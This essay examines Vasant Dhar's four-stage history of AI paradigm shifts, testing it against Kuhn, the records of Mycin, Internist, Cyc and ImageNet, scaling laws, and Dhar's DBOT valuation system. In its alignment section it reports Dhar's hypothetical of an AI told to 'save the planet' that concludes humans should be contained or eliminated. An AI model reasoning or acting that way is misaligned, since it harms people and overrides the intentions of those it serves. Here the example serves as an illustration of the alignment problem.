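# Vasant Dhar on the paradigm shifts in artificial intelligence

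## The essay and its argument

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things that require intelligence in people, such as diagnosing an illness or holding a conversation. Researchers have tried very different approaches since the 1950s. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, sorts most of that history into four stages, which he calls "paradigms", a term he borrows from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In the first stage, expert systems apply knowledge that human specialists have written down. In the second, machine learning programs find relationships in data themselves. In the third, deep learning works directly on images, sound and text. Dhar calls the fourth stage "general intelligence", but he is referring to the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can apply knowledge from one task to another, and not to human-level AI.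 In his account, each new stage took over after a practical obstacle stalled the one before it.

### Dhar and the texts

Dhar witnessed some of the shifts he describes, so he knows at first hand why people dropped one approach for another. He entered AI in 1979 in Pittsburgh, where he studied under Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, and Harry Pople, who worked on the medical diagnosis program Internist. According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Vasant K. Dhar*, Pople supervised his 1984 doctorate, which was about a program that helped people formulate planning models. Dhar has taught at NYU since 1983. In the 1990s he took machine learning to Wall Street, where he spent several years in a proprietary trading group building trading strategies from data, according to MIT's *Biographical Sketch*. NYU Stern's *Vasant Dhar* adds that he later founded a hedge fund that used the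 same methods. The publications in his curriculum vitae, Dhar (2021), follow the stages almost in order: expert systems for managers in 1986, the discovery of patterns in databases in 1993, and deep learning applied to financial series in 2019. His history also influences his choice of cases, since the first expert system he discusses is Internist, which his supervisor worked on.

Dhar has presented his account of AI's paradigm shifts several times. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) went online as a preprint on 2 August 2023, about eight months after the release of ChatGPT. He published a revised version under the same title (Dhar, 2024) in the November 2024 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large society of computer scientists. His book *Thinking With Machines* (2025) followed in November 2025, with a foreword by Scott Galloway and an introduction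 that has the same title as the essay. In an interview recorded on 12 August 2026, Dhar still described the same four stages.

### What Dhar takes from Kuhn

Kuhn set out his theory in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and the physics of motion illustrates its terms. For two centuries physicists worked within Newton's mechanics. They shared a paradigm, which consisted of his laws, his way of setting up a problem and a stock of solved cases, such as the orbit of a planet. Most of their work was normal science, which meant extending the laws to tides, comets and fluids without doubting them. An anomaly is a result that the paradigm gives no reason to expect and cannot easily accommodate. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for changes in the speed of light caused by the Earth's motion through the medium thought to carry it, and found none. Physicists patched their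 theories in several ways without settling the matter, a condition Kuhn calls crisis. Einstein's special relativity (1905) then introduced new ideas of space and time, and physicists' move to it was a revolution, or paradigm shift. Dhar points out that universities still teach Newton's physics, although it breaks down for subatomic particles and for objects moving near the speed of light.

Dhar takes from Kuhn the exemplar, a model solution that shows researchers how to pose and solve the next problem, and the idea that unsolved problems push a field from one paradigm to the next. He says he uses "paradigm" in a "generic" sense, for the theories and methods a community accepts as its guide, and leaves aside the philosophers' dispute over Kuhn's several meanings. He also uses "exemplar" more loosely than Kuhn, for whom it is a concrete achievement. Dhar's exemplars, such as "rules" or "deep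 neural networks", are whole ways of representing knowledge. The computer scientist Cristianini stays closer to Kuhn in *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*, where he looks for the success stories that define what a field is about.

Dhar's account of paradigm shifts became looser between the preprint and the 2024 version. In the preprint, he wrote of a shift "to a new set of theories and methods" and expected today's paradigm to "give way" to one that fixes its faults. In the 2024 version, he wrote that the field's "center of gravity" moves, that the old paradigm may survive alongside the new one, and that today's paradigm will "accommodate others". The later wording is harder to refute because the survival of an old method no longer counts against it.

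Another difference from physics follows from Simon's idea of AI as a "science of the artificial", with which Dhar opens. A natural science describes the world as it is, whereas a science of the artificial has a goal and so belongs with design and engineering. In physics an anomaly is an observation that contradicts a theory. The obstacles in Dhar's history, which he calls bottlenecks, are mostly jobs that people could not do well enough, or cheaply enough, with the tools they had. (The published essay also mistakenly credits Simon with coining the term "artificial intelligence". The credit usually goes to John McCarthy for *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which uses the term and does not have Simon among its four authors. Simon himself disclaimed the term in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996).)

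### The vocabulary of machine learning

Dhar's recurring example is the diagnosis of pneumonia. A model is a formula or program that turns an input into an output, in this case facts about a patient into a probability of pneumonia. People write the model in an expert system, while in machine learning a computer fits it to past cases, a process called training. Each past case is a pair (*X*, *y*), where *X* is what the doctors recorded, such as age and temperature, and *y* is 1 if the patient had pneumonia and 0 if not.

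Training needs a measure of error, the loss function. One common choice is the average squared error over *n* patients:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f_w(X_i)\bigr)^2$$

Here *f* is the model and *w* stands for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. If a patient has pneumonia, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a prediction of 0.2 adds 0.64. Training changes the parameters, usually in many small steps, to reduce the loss. Dhar sees this as a new test of what counts as knowledge. A rule in an expert system was accepted because a specialist stated it, whereas a learned relationship has to predict accurately. He compares this requirement with the philosopher Karl Popper's view that good theories make bold predictions that could turn out false.

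A neural network is a model made of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, and large language models have billions of them. The units are arranged in layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. A "deep" network has several layers between its input and its final answer. In a network that classifies photographs, early layers may come to respond to lines, curves and colours, and later layers to windows, doors and street signs. These features form during training, without a programmer specifying them.

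Pre-training means training a network on a broad body of data before anyone has chosen its task. A large language model pre-trains on text by predicting the next piece of a passage. The training program compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's weights accordingly. Researchers call this self-supervision because the text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label the data.

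Dhar repeats a conjecture that such a narrow task teaches a model so much because continuing a conversation well happens to require learning a great deal about the things people talk about. His example is the sentence "the trophy wouldn't fit into the suitcase because it was too small". Grammar doesn't settle whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase, but a reader who knows about containers can tell that it means the suitcase. In the preprint, Dhar reported that ChatGPT chose the trophy. In the essay published in 2024, he wrote that newer versions chose the suitcase.

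### Four stages, less and less preparation

Dhar summarizes the history in a table. A plus sign marks what a stage adds to the earlier ones, and curation is the human work of selecting, cleaning and labelling what a system learns from.

| Stage | Source of data | Exemplar | Scope | Curation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Human experts | Rules | Follows rules | High |
| Machine learning | + Databases | Rules or networks | + Discovers relationships | Medium |
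| Deep learning | + Sensory data | Deep neural networks | + Senses relationships | Low |
| General intelligence | + Everything | Pre-trained deep neural networks | + Understands the world | Minimal |

The table starts in the mid-1960s. Dhar leaves out earlier game-playing programs because they searched through well-specified problems and contained little knowledge of the world. In the expert systems that came next, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew, typically as IF-THEN rules. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, selected the rules that applied to each case. Getting the knowledge out of people was the bottleneck and could take years, even decades. Rules that made sense individually also gave strange results when combined with many others.

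Machine learning removed that work by letting programs derive the relationships from records. Most AI textbooks before the 1980s did not mention learning, according to Deep Learning with Python's *What is deep learning*. Dhar attributes the shift in the late 1980s and 1990s largely to the growing supply of data from maturing databases and the Internet. But the programs could not use raw data, so someone had to turn a scan into variables such as "inflammation" or "large spots on the liver", and a physician's notes into a few standard items. This feature engineering, together with the cost of labelling outcomes, became the new bottleneck.

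Deep networks learn features directly from the scan, given enough parallel computing hardware to train them, but each model was still tied to one task. A hospital that trained a pneumonia model on its own patients could not count on it to work at another hospital, let alone in another country. According to Dhar, pre-trained models are less tied to a single task because they draw on what people have put online, including both expertise and common sense, and can apply it to cases they weren't specifically trained for.

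In Dhar's account, each stage removes the obstacle that held back the previous one and needs less human preparation. This pattern fits the first two shifts best, where Dhar can name a specific task and the method that eliminated it. The exemplar hardly changes in the last shift. Dhar says that general intelligence and deep learning both use the deep neural network, so the novelty lies in the wider range of data and uses. He calls the curation "minimal", but explains in a footnote that developers still choose the sources and decide how to split text into pieces, and that systems such as ChatGPT get further training on conversations and on human ratings of their answers. Some of the human work has therefore moved from sorting data before training to correcting the system afterwards.

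Dhar concedes that deep learning is worse at explanation than what came before. Anyone can read a rule in an expert system, but a network's knowledge is "smeared" across its weights. He draws here on the philosopher Larry Laudan, who argued that a paradigm gains strength by solving the problems its community thinks most important. AI researchers wanted machines that could see and read, and they accepted that these machines would be opaque.

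### Three conclusions

Dhar concludes from this history that AI has become a general-purpose technology, that trust is the main barrier to its adoption, and that trust and alignment remain unaddressed.

Economists call a technology like electricity a "general-purpose technology". Dhar uses the definition of Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who require that many industries use the technology as an input, that it have room to keep improving, and that it make invention more productive in the industries that use it. He thinks AI arguably meets the first condition already. For the second, he relies on the "scaling laws", the finding that language models predict text more accurately as their builders add computing power, data and parameters. He adds that these laws imply more general intelligence only if skill at predicting text is a good proxy for it. AI's effect on invention in other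 industries is still a forecast. Electricity took decades to raise productivity because owners had to replace motors, redesign factories and retrain workers, and Dhar expects businesses to need a similar overhaul before AI does the same.

Pre-trained models are hard to trust because of the same features that made them so adaptable. Nobody cleans most of the training data, so the models absorb its falsehoods and biases. Nobody can say with confidence why they gave an answer, because their knowledge is stored in billions of weights. They also hallucinate, filling gaps with plausible but false statements, and may answer the same question differently on different occasions, which people do not expect of a machine. Dhar compares using them to talking with an intelligent person "whom you cannot always trust". This is in some tension with his view that AI is already pervasive. Both can be true if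 distrust keeps people from relying on AI for important decisions but not from using it, though he does not say this explicitly.

Alignment is the problem of making a system's goals match what its makers and users intend. Dhar's example is an AI told to "save the planet", which might conclude that humans are the main threat and should be contained or eliminated. Because a general model lacks the single, fixed purpose that designers gave earlier systems, he thinks it is impossible to know whether a system built on it will act as people intend in a given situation. "Unaddressed" is a strong word for this problem, since Dhar himself describes training on human feedback as an attempt to prevent bad behaviour, though he complains that such guardrails do not always work.

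Here Dhar returns to Kuhn and writes that the danger "could become a crisis for the current paradigm". In the preprint he listed a new paradigm, or a merger of neural networks with the older symbolic methods, as possible ways to make AI explainable and truthful. In the published essay he says only that it is not obvious whether the existing paradigm can do so alone.

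## The four stages in the systems that were built

### Expert systems

Researchers at Stanford built the medical program Mycin in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and, later, meningitis. It kept about 500 rules in a permanent store and the facts about the current patient in a temporary one, which Dhar likens to long-term and short-term memory. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) reproduces one of the rules, Rule 036. If an organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to live without oxygen), the rule gives evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*.

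To identify an organism, the inference engine retrieves every rule that has a conclusion about identity, including Rule 036, and checks that rule's three conditions against the temporary store. The doctor has already typed in the stain and the shape. If the store holds nothing about oxygen, the engine tries other rules that might provide the answer, and if they fail it asks the doctor. Once all three conditions hold, it adds "*Bacteroides*, 0.6" to the temporary store, where other rules can use it. If the conditions are uncertain, the engine multiplies the certainty of the least certain one by 0.6, so a belief of 0.5 that the organism is anaerobic gives a conclusion of strength 0.3. A doctor who wonders why the program asked a question can type WHY to see the rule behind it.

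Dhar illustrates the mechanism with a rule of his own that links excess bilirubin to "high pallor", so a program would list excess bilirubin as a possibility for a pale patient. The rule is medically doubtful, because too much bilirubin, a yellow pigment, turns the skin yellow, whereas paleness usually points to anaemia. Some anaemias cause both, because the body makes bilirubin when it breaks down red blood cells, but pallor alone is a poor reason to suspect excess bilirubin. Internist, the program that Dhar's supervisor Harry Pople helped to build, gave general skin pallor a score of 0 as a clue to alcoholic hepatitis, a liver disease that often raises bilirubin. A 0 meant the sign was too common to be useful.

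Internist covered all of internal medicine and compared diseases by points. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes more than 500 disease profiles. Each profile lists findings, with one number for how strongly a finding suggests the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have it. A history of alcoholism adds 10 points to alcoholic hepatitis and jaundice adds 4, but the absence of fever subtracts 15 because most patients with the disease have a fever. The program also deducted points for findings that a disease could not explain. It accepted a diagnosis only if no competitor came within 90 points, and when a few diseases had close scores, it asked the questions most likely to spread those scores apart.

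Dhar recounts that Jack Myers, the physician whose expertise Internist encoded, was using the program when he typed "why are you asking me". It replied with the names of the hypotheses the question was meant to distinguish. A consultation printed in 1981 contains a similar line, the word "DISCRIMINATE" followed by two liver diseases. Such answers were accurate, because the program chose its next question by comparing the hypotheses' scores. But they were not medical explanations, and Miller and colleagues called the program's handling of explanation "shallow". Once Internist had accepted a disease, it attributed every finding in that disease's profile to the disease, including findings that came before it. In one case it treated low blood potassium as a result of a brain disorder that low potassium helps to cause.

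Both programs did respectably in published tests. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) collected prescriptions for ten difficult cases of meningitis from Mycin, five Stanford specialists and several less senior doctors. Eight outside specialists graded the prescriptions without knowing that one set came from a computer. They found 65% of Mycin's acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the Stanford specialists and 62.5% for the best of them. Ten cases is a very small sample, but nobody adjusted the program for the test.

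Miller and colleagues tested Internist on 19 published hospital cases with 43 major diagnoses. The program got 25 right, compared with 28 for the hospital's own doctors and 35 for the experts who had discussed the cases in print. They had begun with 42 cases but dropped 23 because Internist had no profile for at least one of the diseases, so the result overstates the program's ability. They judged Internist too unreliable for clinical use.

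The missing profiles show how serious Dhar's first bottleneck was. Fifteen person-years of work had covered only 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, partly because two people had to learn each other's field. "Pople knew nothing about medicine and I knew nothing about computer science," Myers recalled in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, so he began by taking Pople through real cases in small steps.

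Dhar's other complaint is that rules which make sense individually can work badly together in large numbers. Van Melle, however, thought Mycin's rules were modular, so that a programmer could add or remove one without much effect on the rest. Internist had the problem Dhar describes. People with too much of one form of bilirubin in the blood usually have bilirubin in the urine too. Internist's entry for each finding was reasonable, but the program awarded points for both as if they were independent, and so gave too much weight to the most common explanation.

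Neither program had any common sense. In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to supply it by hand. One example in Lenat (1995) is that each half of a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such things out because readers already know them. According to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat expected Cyc to begin learning by reading once it had enough of this knowledge. Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, but it never began to learn that way.

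Dhar spent several months at the Texas laboratory where Lenat worked, and he called the project "a colossal flop" in a podcast with Gerry Baker of *The Wall Street Journal*. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), however, presented Cyc as ready for practical use. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argued that a person can follow each step of Cyc's reasoning and check where its knowledge came from, which isn't possible with language models. They wanted to combine the two approaches. That is a good argument for explicit knowledge where someone has managed to write it down, but it doesn't answer Dhar's objection that there is too much common sense to write down. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far Cyc got, because Lenat's company was secretive, as Liu complains, and Cyc has no well-known equivalent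 of Mycin's blind test.

### Machine learning

A learning program works from pairs of *X* and *y*, without an expert like Myers. In *Data Science and Prediction* (2013), Dhar had already made accurate prediction the test of what such a program learns. The test must use new cases, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in old cases perfectly and be useless on new ones.

In Dhar's own example, from trading, a program found that trades made when volatility was in its lowest quartile were three times as profitable, and no one could say why. Dhar's lesson is that people find the pattern before the reason for it. No knowledge engineer could have got this rule out of a trader, because no trader knew it. But people who don't know why a pattern holds can't tell when it is about to stop. A program that tries thousands of patterns will also find some that arise by chance, which is another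 reason to insist on testing patterns on new data.

A trading program can make money even if its predictions are only slightly better than chance. Dhar told Baker that his programs were right between 50% and 54% of the time. Suppose a program wins 52% of its trades, every trade wins or loses the same amount, and the outcomes are independent. After 100 trades, it has about a 30% chance of having lost money. After 10,000 trades, the expected number of wins is 5,200, with a standard deviation of about 50, and the chance of an overall loss is about 3 in 100,000. Real trades vary in how much they win or lose, are not independent, and have costs, but a small edge suited high-frequency trading because it becomes more reliable over many trades.

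People still had to decide what went into *X*. This second bottleneck is clear in finance, where "factor models" explain a share's return by a handful of variables, such as the company's size or its price relative to its book value. Someone has to think of each variable and find a way to measure it. Dhar and Sedoc (2025) point out in *DBOT* that a shift in competition within an industry, which an analyst would pick up from the news, is hard to reduce to such a factor.

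### Deep learning

A deep network for images starts from the brightness of each pixel. The first layer slides a small grid of weights across the picture, and at every position it multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds the results. If the weights are −1 on the left of the grid and +1 on the right, the total is large wherever a dark area has a bright one to its right, so this grid detects vertical edges. The next layer does the same to the output of the first and can respond to edges that meet in a corner. The weights begin as random numbers, and training turns them into detectors like these.

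A 2012 contest to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories produced the result that convinced many researchers. Each program could make five guesses per photograph. The network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on features designed by people. The network had 60 million parameters and trained for five or six days on two graphics processors, which fits Dhar's remark that parallel hardware was critical. It learned its own features, but people still had to label its 1.2 million training photographs by hand.

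A model's performance also still depended on where its data came from. The evidence for Dhar's point about pneumonia models comes from *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018), which used about 158,000 X-rays from three American institutions. The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it; guessing gives 0.5. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from institutions outside their training data. A network trained on X-rays from two of the institutions scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two and 0.815 on X-rays from the third.

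Zech and colleagues also found part of the reason. Networks could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, and pneumonia was far more common in the images from one hospital (34%) than in those from the other (1%). Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. This supports Dhar's claim, but it complicates the remedy he sees in the next stage, learning from many places at once, because pooling the two hospitals' data gave the network a shortcut that neither hospital's data contained separately.

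### General intelligence

Predicting text teaches a language model about other things partly because of how training measures error. If a model gives the correct next word a probability *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. If Dhar's sentence about the trophy and the suitcase continues "so she bought a bigger suitcase", a model that gives the last word a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Training reduces this loss, so it favours internal computations that correctly capture the relation between trophies and suitcases, and the same applies to every other subject people write about.

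ChatGPT's failure on this sentence in the preprint and its success in the published essay are only limited evidence about common sense. Even in the preprint, Dhar credited the same kind of network with working out what "it" refers to in another pair of sentences, in which a chicken doesn't cross the road because "it" was wet (the road) or tired (the chicken). The trophy sentence had also been on the Internet for years, so the answer may have been in later models' training data. A large set of new puzzles is a better test. Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) wrote about 44,000 for *WinoGrande*, on which people score 94%. OpenAI reported a score of 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023, so the improvement went well beyond one famous example.

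Dhar told Baker that all this was "pure serendipity", in that Google wanted to complete sentences in Gmail and the task turned out to require knowledge of the world. The published record does not support that origin. Vaswani and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, the type of network behind these models, in *Attention Is All You Need* and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI then trained a transformer to predict the text of several thousand books, to see whether the knowledge would carry over to tasks such as answering questions. Gmail's sentence completion came out about a month before that paper. Researchers were surprised, however, by how much the method could achieve as the models grew.

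Kaplan and colleagues (2020) put numbers on that growth in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When they increased model size and data in step with computing power *C*, the average loss *L* fell along a smooth curve:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}, \qquad \frac{L(10C)}{L(C)} = 10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$$

Ten times the computing power thus cuts the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss would take 2 to the power of 20, or about a million, times as much computing power. This kind of progress is dependable but very expensive, and the formula doesn't predict which abilities a given fall in loss will bring.

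Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) later found, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that developers had been making models too big for the amount of text they trained on. Their model with 70 billion parameters beat one with 280 billion that had used the same computing power. By 2025 developers were also scaling up training after pre-training, rewarding models for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions and letting them write out long chains of reasoning before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported that this training raised one model's score on a hard mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. In 2026 AI's help with research became another factor. The evaluator METR, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice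 as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Dhar's essay relies on the 2020 law and covers only the progress that came from scaling up pre-training.

### From Internist to the Damodaran bot

Dhar himself has built a fourth-stage system, DBOT, which, like Internist, imitates one expert. It values companies in the manner of Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at NYU. Dhar and Sedoc first tried simpler methods. When they asked ChatGPT in November 2024 whether to buy certain shares, it reversed its answers on two of them within minutes after a small change in wording. They then trained a language model further on Damodaran's blog, but it reproduced his prose style and not his analysis.

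Dividing the job among several "agents" (language models with separate instructions) worked. One uses Damodaran's spreadsheet to turn forecasts of sales growth, profit margin, cost of capital and sales per dollar invested into a value for the company. Others read the news, vary the assumptions, draw charts and write the report, and a supervisor decides which to call next. The system takes a few minutes to value a company. It valued the Chinese carmaker BYD at $420 a share, within a range of $417 to $468 under different assumptions.

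Internist's builders needed 15 person-years to write down what doctors knew. Dhar and Sedoc could skip most of that work, partly because language models can read and partly because Damodaran had already written down what he knew. He has published thousands of valuations, and they say no other finance expert has done anything similar. They still had to lay out his method step by step, much as a knowledge engineer would.

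Damodaran thought the BYD report "for the most part, well done" but too long. Asked what was missing, he named three questions he would have started with: whether the switch to electric cars will go as smoothly as forecast, what role the Chinese government will play, and whether BYD will end up confined to the cheap end of the market. Dhar and Sedoc concede that DBOT cannot yet come up with such questions. Internist had a similar weakness. It worked on one group of competing diseases at a time, and Miller and colleagues wrote that it had "tunnel vision" and could not take a broad view of a complicated patient. There is also less evidence for DBOT than for Internist. Pathologists had settled the right answers in Internist's 19 cases, while the evidence for DBOT is one expert's opinion of one report and a later rise in BYD's share price.

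### The three tests of a general-purpose technology

Dhar's larger claim is that this stage has made AI a general-purpose technology. The first two tests, wide use across industries and continuing improvement, look easier to pass in 2026 than when he wrote. More than a billion people use AI. That figure doesn't measure use across industries, but the users include programmers, scientists and office workers, so AI is an input to a good deal of production. The gains from training on checkable problems and METR's estimate are both evidence that progress has sped up.

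The third test, more invention in the industries that use AI, is harder. Programming is a good place to look because AI reached it early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A 30% increase in releases is still large, but most of the extra code did not turn into products.

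The figures for the whole economy show even less. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. Those gains come from spending on building AI and wealth from owning shares in it. Furman described the signs of actual productivity gains as "debatable and not large". Dhar told Baker that he expects AI to "supercharge" productivity, and sooner than electricity did. If the delay is anything like electricity's, he should expect weak figures in 2026, but they aren't yet evidence for his forecast.

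## Whether the field's history fits Kuhn's pattern

A paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense changes which problems researchers think matter and what they count as a good solution, not just which tools they use. AI went through at least one such shift, when learning from data displaced hand-written knowledge. The later steps in Dhar's history are less clearly shifts of this kind.

### Two stages with one exemplar

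If an exemplar defines a paradigm, the last two stages are one paradigm, because Dhar names the deep neural network as the exemplar of both. On this reading, ChatGPT came from normal science, in which researchers applied a known method to more data with more computing power.

Dhar replies that he uses "paradigm" generically, for a way of thinking that a community favours, and that this way of thinking did change. In 2015, a company that wanted to sort customer complaints would collect thousands of labelled complaints and train a network for that one job. Today it can describe the job to an existing model in a sentence or two. This is a new way to pose a problem, which is what an exemplar should provide. Dhar could therefore defend the fourth shift better if his exemplar were the whole procedure of training a model once and adapting it to many tasks.

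Bommasani and colleagues made roughly this argument in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model" for what Dhar calls a pre-trained model. They describe three steps. At each step, systems learn something that people used to design, and something else becomes standard across applications. In machine learning, systems learn how to do a task from examples, and many applications share a learning algorithm. In deep learning, systems also learn the features, and many applications share a type of network. With foundation models, training produces abilities that nobody specified, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and many applications share the same model.

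This explains what was new about the last step even though the type of network stayed the same. It also explains why every product built on a model can inherit the model's flaws, a risk that Dhar's table leaves out. Dhar's version is better on the beginning, because he explains why researchers stopped writing rules.

### Additions and losses

The plus signs in Dhar's table indicate accumulation, whereas Kuhn defined revolutions as breaks in accumulation. In his account, a new paradigm replaces at least part of an incompatible older one, and the two sides lack some of the shared standards they would need to settle the dispute. An astronomer, for instance, cannot hold both that the Earth stands still and that it moves. But engineers can easily combine rules and a neural network in one product. DBOT, for example, uses language models together with a spreadsheet of fixed formulas.

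Dhar answers that an old paradigm may coexist with a new one, as Newtonian physics does with relativity. But physicists keep Newton's equations because relativity implies that they are nearly right at low speeds. No theory of neural networks yields Mycin's rules as an approximation. Rules survive in AI because for some jobs they are cheaper or easier to check, a common reason for old tools to survive in engineering.

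His other reply is Laudan's point about the problems a community values most, which allows deep learning to gain in perception and lose in explanation. This loss fits Kuhn better than the plus signs in Dhar's table do. Kuhn's example was the theory that metals contain phlogiston, which explained why metals resemble one another. The chemistry that replaced it could not explain the resemblance at first. If Dhar's table had also used minus signs, its third row would have shown a similar loss.

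Laudan, also a critic of Kuhn, thought that rival research traditions usually exist side by side and that scientists can compare them by the problems they solve. Dhar's replies, which appeal to coexistence and to weighing problems, are both closer to Laudan's picture of science than to Kuhn's.

### Changing standards among language researchers

The best evidence that standards changed comes from *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, for which Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing. The oldest remembered a small community that judged programs by demonstrations and was impressed by anything no machine had done before. In the 1990s statistical methods displaced hand-written rules, and researchers began to compare scores on shared test sets, or benchmarks. Some interviewees said this helped the field move on from elegant methods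 that worked badly. Others regretted that funders stopped supporting ideas that did not score well at once, which held back neural networks until about 2011. People who disagree about whether elegance or a score shows good work lack a common standard in Kuhn's sense. The change also matches Dhar's remark that accurate prediction became the test of knowledge.

The interviewees described later changes as cycles that repeat every few years. After an important paper, many researchers apply its method to one task after another until the easy results run out. Others then study the method's flaws and look for alternatives, and a breakthrough starts the next cycle. Many interviewees called these turns "paradigm shifts", though Gururaja and colleagues note that they often used the term differently from Kuhn. The interviewees disagreed about whether building ever larger models was routine application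 of an existing method or real exploration, which is much the same question as whether Dhar's fourth stage is a new paradigm.

The field had never before depended so heavily on a few shared programs and models. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in its main archive cited BERT, a pre-trained language model from Google. Only two other papers had ever been cited by more than 20% in a single year. This supports Dhar's view that pre-training changed how researchers work, and it fits Bommasani and colleagues' account even better, because researchers shared the model itself. But the interviewees were mostly at North American institutions and had all published at least three papers, so the study misses people who left as the field turned away from linguistics. ChatGPT also came out just as the interviews began, which may have made the latest change seem larger.

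### What the four stages leave out

Dhar does not include search and game playing among his stages. Yet he writes that game-playing search "dominated" the first generation of AI research, so by his own definition it was probably a paradigm. Leaving it out also hides the roots of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its own actions. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel's checkers program was already improving by playing against itself. Such a program produces its own data, which Dhar does not list as a separate source.

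Neural networks are also older than Dhar's sequence suggests. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of the neuron in 1943, which Dhar mentions in passing. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise images using 400 light sensors and electric motors that adjusted its weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a simplified, one-layer version could not compute "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), and funding for neural networks dried up.

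*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes AI's history as a long rivalry between this "connectionist" camp and the "symbolic" camp, which wrote explicit rules. A small group of symbolic researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the money that two American military funders spent on AI research from 1964 to 1974, and had access to scarce computers. Dhar's bottlenecks explain why expert systems lost ground, but not why neural networks took so long to gain it. That delay was due partly to money and influence, and also to weak hardware and a lack of data.

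A researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed recalled the 2012 meeting where the winners of the ImageNet contest presented their network. Someone asked Yann LeCun whether it differed fundamentally from the networks he had invented in the 1980s, and he replied that they were exactly the same. The story is second-hand and probably exaggerated, but it illustrates that deep learning's exemplar was over twenty years old when it came to dominate the field.

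This objection is weaker than it seems. Kuhn knew that Aristarchus had put the Sun at the centre of the universe some eighteen centuries before Copernicus, but still dated the revolution to Copernicus. Dhar's stages likewise mark when an approach became dominant, and researchers can check those dates by counting papers.

### Dates from the publication record

Cristianini (2014) applied Kuhn's ideas to the contents of AI's longest-running conference series. He treats the rise of data-driven methods as a paradigm shift because researchers replaced their exemplary success stories, and with them their goals and expectations. This supports Dhar's view that the first of his shifts was a paradigm shift. The article came out two years after deep learning won the ImageNet competition, which was too early to judge his later shifts.

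Cardon and colleagues collected 106,278 connectionist and 65,522 symbolic publications by searching a large database for terms such as "perceptron" and "expert system". They compared how many works each group cited from each period between 1935 and 2005. Connectionist work led at first, symbolic work led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work led again from the mid-1990s. Dhar gives similar dates for expert systems, the mid-1960s to the late 1980s. But citations partly reflect which earlier work later researchers acknowledge. The search terms also left out methods that are neither symbolic nor neural, so the count cannot show whether machine learning was a separate stage before deep learning. In another test, an algorithm grouped the 100 most cited authors in papers mentioning AI by how often other papers cite them together. It found two groups, one for each camp, which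 looks more like a lasting rivalry than a sequence of four paradigms.

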